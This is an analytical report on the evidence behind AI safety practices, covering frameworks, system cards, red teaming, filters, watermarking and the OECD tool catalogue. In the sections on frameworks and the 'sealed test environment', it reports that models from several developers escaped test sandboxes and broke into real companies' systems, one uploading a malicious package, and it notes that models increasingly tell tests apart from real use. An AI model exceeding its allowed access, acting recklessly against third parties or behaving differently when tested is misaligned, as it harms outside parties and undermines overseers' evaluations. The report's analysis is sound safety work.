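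Their 2025 update cites a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary promises. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring measures that outsiders can see. But companies have good reasons to keep security confidential, so they may have done more than the researchers could observe.

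A more basic objection, from Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), is that a developer that keeps its models within thresholds it wrote itself has shown that it can enforce its own policy, but not that society would accept the remaining risk or that the model is safe once people connect it to other tools and systems. Singhal accepts that such limits can still lower the risk.

### Have frameworks changed any decisions?

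In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without something like the company's policy. Many departments had to help, from the engineers who ran the classifiers to the staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and a public goal gave them a reason to make time for the work.

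Karnofsky worked on the policy and led its latest rewrite, so he is not a neutral source. But he is open about his doubts, which makes his account more believable. He is unsure the effort was worth it, and he thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed because the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary precautions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out similar risks. Both had frameworks too, so there is no leading company without one for comparison. Anthropic's policy probably led it to build safeguards that made its models harder to misuse, but it is unknown whether these prevented an attack. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models were, and described the results as ambiguous.

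The company also relaxed its security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Its list of past policy versions shows that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky thinks protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. He may be right, but a requirement is weaker than it looks if the company can relax it when it falls due. The company also admits in the list to some lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. It is more serious that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, because a test that underestimates a model will not trigger the safeguards.

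OpenAI made a more expensive decision in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

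However, the framework was not the only cause. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's account makes it possible to separate some of the effects:

- Right after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet.
- After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it began to monitor all of the model's work with tools.
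- It attributes the slowdown in training, including the two-week pause, to both events.

The framework therefore probably led to the extra monitoring, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the pause. A company without a framework might also stop training after its models broke into another firm. OpenAI's framework was in force when the break-in happened, and the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. One incident does not show that the framework was useless, since there might have been more incidents without it.

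OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of these safeguards, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored activity needs. The company has since released Astra models to the public, so the framework at most delayed them. The framework allows the release of models rated one level lower, at "high", as long as the required safeguards are in place. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with that rating in July 2025.

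### When a commitment becomes too expensive

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that implied commitment and introduced a public list of safety goals and a report on overall risk every three to six months. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

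Anthropic argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. If it paused alone, less careful rivals could take the lead. Its tests had also proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the existing safeguards stayed in place and that an escape clause had always made the promise to pause conditional. They were unhappy about the change at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about a commitment the company would probably not have kept.

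Karnofsky gives another reason, which applies to strict frameworks in general. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. Still, a rule that requires a very damaging response to a danger can distort the test for that danger.

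Companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to promise less without publishing more. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already weakened its framework in August 2025, changing "would" to "may" in several places and dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic explained its revision at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's changes. They add that a company's practice may stay the same when its document changes.

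In its new policy, Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable, which is a sensible rule about copying.

### System cards

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document a developer publishes about a new model. It usually describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. Companies publish cards partly because they committed to disclosure in their own frameworks. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for each major release. The practice is now common enough that a missing card attracts criticism, as when xAI released Grok 4 without one despite having committed to share test results.

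The companies argue that cards let the public see what a model can do and why they released it. Having to explain a decision in public may also improve it. Karnofsky saw this happen with a longer document, Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is only one insider's impression, but publication could plausibly affect decisions in this way.

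Cards can also show how weak the evidence is. Anthropic admitted in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was finding it harder to rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. It then published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. This gave readers more information, but does not show that anyone was safer as a result.

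Outsiders have trouble checking what a card leaves out. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research showing that test reports omit details readers need to interpret them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A useful check would be to compare old cards with later incidents to see how often the developer had warned of the problem.

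### Safety cases

Safety cases kept spreading after the Nimrod disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car and other industries adopted them later. AI researchers began to promote them in about 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks.

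Supporters justified safety cases for AI largely by their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification holds only if AI developers also borrow those industries' methods, which they think developers have mostly not done. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they begin to design a system and update it until they scrap the system. AI developers mostly write theirs once a model exists, to argue that it is safe to release. To show that an aircraft is safe, its makers have to test it, for example by firing birds at an engine, and also show that they made careful decisions throughout the design.

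The AI versions sometimes leave out the argument as well. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues warn that developers could end up with "paper safety", in which a document only confirms what they had already decided.

AI developers could answer that they have to rely more on tests than engine makers do, because engineers specify what an engine will do, while an AI model's abilities emerge from training and are hard to predict. That is a fair point, but developers still choose the training data and methods, and they could explain how those choices reduce the danger.

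Copying safety cases more faithfully from older industries would not settle whether they work. Habli has acknowledged elsewhere that there is little empirical evidence of their benefits. The use of safety cases in those industries therefore shows mainly that the method is established.

Developers say that safety cases make them justify their safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic has partly moved away from this approach. Its policy used to require an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of models able to automate the work of a junior researcher, but version 3.0 dropped that requirement. Karnofsky prefers the new risk reports because they can conclude that the risk is high, whereas the author of a safety case starts from the premise that the system meets a standard. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about safety cases after the Nimrod inquiry.

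### Outside assessment

Outside assessors test a company's models or inspect how it manages risk. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most assessors relied on public information and products. Companies that gave more access did so through individually negotiated contracts and could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

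Two announcements in late 2026 partly answered that objection. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

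These terms let assessors publish conclusions that the company dislikes, which is an improvement. But a redaction could still remove the figure a conclusion depends on, and a delayed report could appear after the model is in use. The agreed scope also limits what assessors can examine and therefore what they can report.

OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have responded to the same incidents and public pressure. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Brundage and colleagues similarly cite financial audits and product testing to argue that outsiders need confidential information to check a company's claims. The argument may still be right, but some of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain if companies accept it. METR also helped to develop the idea of frameworks, so it has some stake in their reputation.

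Close access can also weaken independence. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification. They also draw on the Challenger and Three Mile Island disasters, but acknowledge that three cases can show how oversight fails, not how often.

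The new agreements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether they change decisions. It would be a good sign if an assessor found a serious problem that the company's own staff had missed, and the company then changed the model or its release.

| Practice | What it consists of | How it spread, and by what pressure | Evidence that it changes decisions or reduces harm | What is missing |
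|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with promised safeguards if a model has them | From Anthropic in 2023 to at least 12 companies by 2025, through imitation, the Seoul commitments and then law | Probably led to stronger safeguards at Anthropic and more monitoring at OpenAI; effect on harm unmeasured | Proof that the safeguards are sufficient; outside checks on results as well as procedures |
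| System cards | A published account of a model's tests, results and safeguards | Peer expectations and companies' own promises to disclose | One insider's account that a similar report discouraged staff from loosening safeguards; effect on harm unmeasured | Full test details; a way to detect withheld results; comparison with later incidents |
| Safety cases | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe | Borrowed from older industries, then promoted by researchers and a government institute | Little evidence of benefit even in older industries; effect on AI releases unmeasured | Arguments that begin at the design stage; a test of whether writing them exposes hazards |
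| Outside assessment | Independent experts test models or inspect the company | Case-by-case contracts, then agreements with embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 | Too early to tell for the new agreements | Publication free of company redactions and delays; a record of problems found and decisions changed |

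## Which technical safety practices have spread without evidence?

A frontier safety framework can reduce harm only if a company's tests detect dangerous abilities and its safeguards stop people from using them. Leading AI developers rely on much the same tests and safeguards. There is good evidence that some of these do their immediate job; filters, for example, block most attacks in trials. But no published study seems to compare real attacks or injuries with and without any of these practices, so the evidence goes no further than the second of the three questions, whether a practice changes the thing it acts on.

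### Red teaming

A red team of people or AI models tries to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them. The US military was using the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and a US executive order on AI had mentioned red teaming eight times.

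*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises from this first wave, including ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The organisers did not agree on what red teaming was, who should do it or what to report. They published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found in only three of the six cases. Some testers with little time kept repeating attacks that worked easily, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues thought that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but that offering it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

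Red teaming has become more orderly since then, though not uniform. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by January 2025, using one scheme to describe the threats. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team still acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works. The European Union's 2025 code of practice gives makers of the most advanced models guidance on evaluating them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point to comprehensive guidelines for red teams, but also to research that casts doubt on whether two teams would get the same result. A team's findings still depend on its members, its instructions, the tools the model can use and how many times the team tries.

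Attackers' success rate depends heavily on how many tries they get. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten tries got past models' safeguards about half the time. If each try were independent, a single try would succeed about 7 per cent of the time and at least one of 50 tries would succeed 97 per cent of the time, so a company could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model.

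Red teams find many real weaknesses. One public contest produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers then train their models to resist the attacks they know about, and the success rate of new attacks has fallen somewhat over time. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that a model is safe, for the reason Herley gave about computer security.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) compare red teaming to testing software. Even a simple program has too many possible paths for anyone to check them all, and a language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can test every input. The paper argues that companies use announcements and research plans to fill the gap between the safety their tests can show and the safety people want. That is a fair criticism of a company that treats red teaming as proof of safety. But a red team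 that helped remove half of a model's weaknesses could prevent a good deal of misuse, even though it couldn't guarantee safety.

### Dangerous-capability tests and the novice trial

Frontier safety frameworks commonly require dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company.

The cheapest way to evaluate an AI model's biological risk is a written test. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether this knowledge would help a beginner do laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot with Los Alamos National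 Laboratory staff who had never done such work.

In a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training.

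Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But the people with AI tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Of those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

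These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

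The trial was more informative about how difficult laboratory work is. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters and specialists predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. The forecasts were clearly too high for beginners, since a 27 per cent success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, and there were 4. The forecasters also expected AI to make success a little more than twice as likely. They may have been wrong about that too, but the trial can't rule it out.

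### Why written tests were a poor guide

The written tests did predict performance on other written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with models from the same period and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

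The two studies used similar models but reached very different results, probably because one measured written answers and the other measured laboratory work. So a company that saw only the scores for written answers could easily have overestimated how much its model would help a beginner in a laboratory in 2025.

There are good reasons not to apply the trial's result to later models. Researchers from SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They concentrated on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had simply requested several pieces, including the right ones.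 Only 29 went on to use both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

The hands-on part looks much easier when only the people who chose correctly are counted, because the success rate rises from 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 out of 29 (41 per cent). Those people may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

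The written tests are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test tasks no longer reveal much about what new models can do that older ones could not. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent improvements have been concentrated in those. Developers are also trying new kinds of test, including one described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) in which the model carried out simulated laboratory work. Someone would still have to check whether success in the simulation predicts success in a laboratory.

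More trials would help, and this one's $1.9 million cost is comparable to that of developing a major written test. But trials are slow, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. METR therefore proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. That seems sensible for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but it is much riskier for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back once people have downloaded it.

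### When the sealed test environment is not sealed

To test whether a model can hack, developers usually give it a simulated network to attack. The practice depends on the simulation having no connection to real systems. Restricting a model this way is called sandboxing, which Bengio and colleagues consider an effective way to limit the harm an AI agent can do.

In the summer of 2026 that assumption failed at several companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were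 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Meta and Google had similar incidents, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face. At least four leading developers therefore relied on a barrier that failed, and their tests caused the kind of break-ins they were meant to help prevent.

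Hacking tests are still worth running, because a developer that stopped might release a model without knowing what it could do. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests ran safely, but the barrier itself is easy to check. Before each test, someone can try to reach the internet from inside the simulation, and a second system can cut the connection if any traffic gets out. Several similar failures in one summer suggest that accidents at different labs are not independent.

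Researchers had worried more about the opposite problem, in which a model detects a test and behaves better than it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If so, good behaviour in a test can mislead a developer. In the summer incidents, the models' assumption that everything was a test may have made their behaviour worse.

### Safety benchmarks

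A safety benchmark might measure how often a model repeats a common falsehood, shows bias or agrees to a harmful request. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, and anyone can run the same one on two models. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when making decisions about releasing models.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether better safety scores reflect work on safety. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and found that many of the safety scores they checked followed it closely. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after training a larger model and doing no extra safety work.

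The improvement may be real whatever caused it. If a model gives fewer false answers about medicines because it knows more, patients are still better off. The correlation is a problem mainly when a company credits a safety technique, because the model may have improved for other reasons. Comparing versions of the same model with and without the technique would address much of this problem. The same increase in ability could also make the model more useful to an attacker, which a benchmark about false answers would not show.

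*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests on a benchmark, the result supports a claim about similar requests made in a similar way. It provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a person who rewords a request after each refusal, and no evidence about whether the answer would have enabled that person to hurt anyone.

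### Refusal training

Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, mostly with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works roughly like this:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several answers to the same request, with a refusal ranked above a dangerous answer.
3. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer.
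4. The first model produces new answers, and training adjusts it towards those that the second model scores highly.

Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they train the model to refuse known attacks. Bengio and colleagues call this an effective way to make models resist misuse, and the falling success rate of attacks supports their claim.

The protection is still incomplete. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. These were self-reports, and some of the information may have been harmless or easy to find elsewhere. Users of open-weight models can undo refusal training with a small amount of further training, so it offers little protection there against someone determined to remove it.

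Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. SecureBio therefore tests models on 542 biology prompts, both harmless and dangerous. A chart in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' results were stable in October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent. A system card describes a model's safeguards at launch, so it may not match what the model refuses a few months later.

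### Filters on requests and answers

Filters like the classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards do not depend on the model's training, so they can block a request that the model would have answered. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as "very effective" against accidental harm and misuse, but add that filters need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

The best-known trial supports that rating. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of Anthropic's filters on 10,000 artificial attacks. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing use by 23.7 per cent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four people got through every level. A newer version, described in *Constitutional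 Classifiers++* (2026), needed far less computing power and refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic tested its own product in both cases, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still block many of the requests a small group of people makes. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns molecular biology. If a filter blocks 0.05 per cent of all requests, and all of those are about molecular biology, it blocks half of the molecular biology requests. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a technique for preparing patient samples and displayed a notice that its safeguards had flagged the session. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's.

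This prompt illustrates why blocked requests are an imperfect measure of prevented harm, though one prompt is little evidence of these models' general quality. Anyone whose request is blocked, whether a researcher or an attacker, can ask another model. The filter prevents harm only if the alternatives are worse or the delay makes the attacker give up.

In the novice trial, people using models without these filters completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. Filters on mid-2025 models may therefore have prevented little harm by beginners in the laboratory, although the trial was too small to be sure and did not cover experts. This was not a good reason to delay filters, because METR points out that they take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial finds a danger will be late.

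Spelda and Stritecky cite a mathematical result that no general procedure can correctly classify every possible output as harmful or harmless. This rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show whether a filter can stop most attackers. Because no filter is perfect, developers combine filters with refusal training, which helps most when the two fail on different requests.

### Removing dangerous training data

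Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting material from its training text. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, since their users can switch off filters and train away refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. The models that had not seen the text knew much less about the subject but performed about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models protected by other methods did. But they could still use dangerous information included in a request.

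This is good evidence, because the researchers controlled what each model learned. The method may not work as well for the largest models, whose training data is so vast that some dangerous text will probably get past the filter. A filter that deletes too much will also remove useful biology. Bengio and colleagues add that removing data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

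### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text, images, sound or video as AI-generated. Developers hope it will make fake images and machine-written propaganda easier to detect.

Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing the model's choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. About half the words in ordinary text are favoured ones. The chance that an ordinary 200-word text contains 130 or more is less than one in 50,000. For a 40-word text with the same proportion, 26 or more, the chance is about one in 25. The method can identify a long essay reliably but is much less useful for a short social media post.

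In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri and colleagues (2024) tested Google's text watermark on about 20 million responses from its chatbot and found no noticeable loss of quality. This shows the watermark is practical, but people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple changes, and Bengio and colleagues describe their use across the industry as inconsistent.

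The people likely to do the most harm have the strongest reason to avoid the watermark. A student who doesn't know about it will leave it in, but someone running a disinformation campaign can choose a model without one. Viewers may also trust unmarked images more than they should. A detection rate measured on unaltered text is little help in assessing either problem. A better test would be to show people marked and unmarked fakes and measure how many they believe or share.

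The table ranks the practices by how good the evidence is that they do their immediate job. No one has yet measured how much harm any of them prevents.

| Practice | How it works | Meant to prevent | Use | Best direct evidence | Gap between the measure and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Misuse and accidental harmful answers | Common at leading developers | Attack success fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent in Anthropic's trial | A blocked user can turn to another model |
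| Removing dangerous training data | Developers delete hazardous text before training | Dangerous knowledge, especially in open-weight models | Some developers; extent unclear | Controlled comparison of small models with and without the text | Larger models may still learn it, and users can supply it |
| Refusal training | The model learns from human rankings and known attacks | Compliance with harmful requests | Nearly universal among large developers | Falling success rate of attacks over time | Refusals on test prompts may not stop persistent users, who can also retrain open-weight models |
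| Red teaming | People or models attack the system to find weaknesses | Misuse of weaknesses nobody has found | Standard at large developers | Thousands of real weaknesses found | Finding nothing does not show safety, and teams' results vary |
| Watermarking | A hidden pattern marks AI-made content | Deception with fake content | Several large developers, inconsistently | Reliable detection of long, unaltered text with little loss of quality | Deceivers can remove the mark or use another model |
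| Dangerous-capability tests | The model attempts tasks linked to severe harm | Release of a dangerous model without safeguards | Common in frontier safety frameworks | High written scores in 2025, but no significant gain in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Test scores may over- or underestimate real help, and results age quickly |
| Safety benchmarks | Fixed questions with a scoring rule | Unsafe behaviour in general | Nearly universal | Many scores closely follow general capability | A higher score may reflect a more capable model or one that recognises the test |

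## Do AI practice repositories check whether measures work?

Most of the practices that AI companies share also appear in public repositories, where other companies and regulators look for ideas. Whether an ineffective measure can spread through these repositories depends on how the publisher decides which measures to add or remove, and whether it records any evidence that they work.

### Criticised measures in the OECD catalogue

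The clearest case of a repository spreading faulty measures concerns fairness rather than catastrophes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit, published a review of the tools, from questionnaires to software, that governments and international bodies offer for assessing AI systems.

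In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) looked for three measures that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule. More than 38 per cent of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or used at least one. That would be seven tools, since Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that they examined 18 closely. Kaye and Dixon also found 15 entries in the OECD catalogue that used or mentioned the measures. Nine involved SHAP, three LIME and three the four-fifths rule.

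The four-fifths rule comes from American employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, officials generally suspect a problem if an employer selects people from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If a company hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, and officials may look more closely.

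*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traced the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972 and found no official reason for choosing 80 per cent. By one account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70 and people who wanted 90, and it spared officials from running statistical tests they were not equipped to do. Federal regulators, who had up to 80,000 investigations a year, used the rule to decide which ones to pursue. They called it a "rule of thumb" and warned that it was not a legal definition.

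Computer scientists then turned it into a definition. Under their formula, a set of decisions has "disparate impact", the legal term for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group, if the ratio is 0.8 or less. Several popular fairness toolkits include this formula.

The formula doesn't account for the number of people involved. If a company hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6 and the company fails, although the gap could easily be chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and it passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. American courts therefore give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also ask whether the employer's policy caused the gap, whether the business needed the policy, and which population to use for comparison. For firefighters in Brooklyn, that might be the people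 of Brooklyn or of all New York.

The coded rule has also spread to places where the original never applied. The main American fair-lending regulations do not mention it, but Singapore's central bank refers to it in guidance for financial firms.

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why an AI system made a particular decision. SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan. Knowing only one applicant's income would move the estimate to 70 per cent, knowing only their years in work would move it to 60, and knowing both would move it to 90. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 25 points, and by the same method assigns 15 to years in work.

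The calculation is correct, but its result depends on which facts the modeller treats as separate players. If the lender also records tax paid, which nearly duplicates income, the two may split the credit, making income look less important than it is. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular.

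LIME makes small random changes to one case, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simpler formula to the results. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. Researchers have also shown that someone can manipulate a model so that both methods give misleading explanations.

Both methods have uses. A developer who knows the limits of SHAP can use it to look for errors in a model, but giving a rejected applicant a SHAP score as the reason for the rejection is much riskier. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well these methods work in practice. The 38 per cent figure also counts tools that only mention a method. One example in the review is a 2021 paper by NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, that refers to SHAP and LIME only briefly. The review therefore shows that official tools included criticised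 measures without adequate warnings, but not how many bad decisions resulted.

### What the OECD has changed

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool, did not endorse or recommend any of them, and was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool.

By July 2026 the catalogue still relied mainly on submissions and popularity. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, anyone can submit a tool, and software is added automatically if it is among the most popular AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT fills in some of the labels, such as a tool's purpose and intended users, and someone then reviews them.

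The only stated reason for removing an entry is that nobody has updated it for two years. A developer can therefore keep a faulty tool listed indefinitely by updating its entry, and a sound tool that needs no changes could be removed.

The OECD is inconsistent about whether it vets the tools in its catalogue. It tells people who submit a tool that it will vet their submission for accuracy and objectivity before publication. But in a disclaimer at the bottom of the catalogue, it states that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed", and in its disclosures it adds that it does not independently verify whether the information is accurate or valid. Perhaps the staff check that an entry describes a real tool fairly, but not that the tool works.

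Some of the criticised methods are still listed. In February 2026 the OECD described SHAP as "theoretically sound" and gave no warning about its limits. The entry displayed 18,717 citations and 11,500 GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like. These numbers show that SHAP is well known, not that it works, since a paper that criticises it also adds to the citation count.

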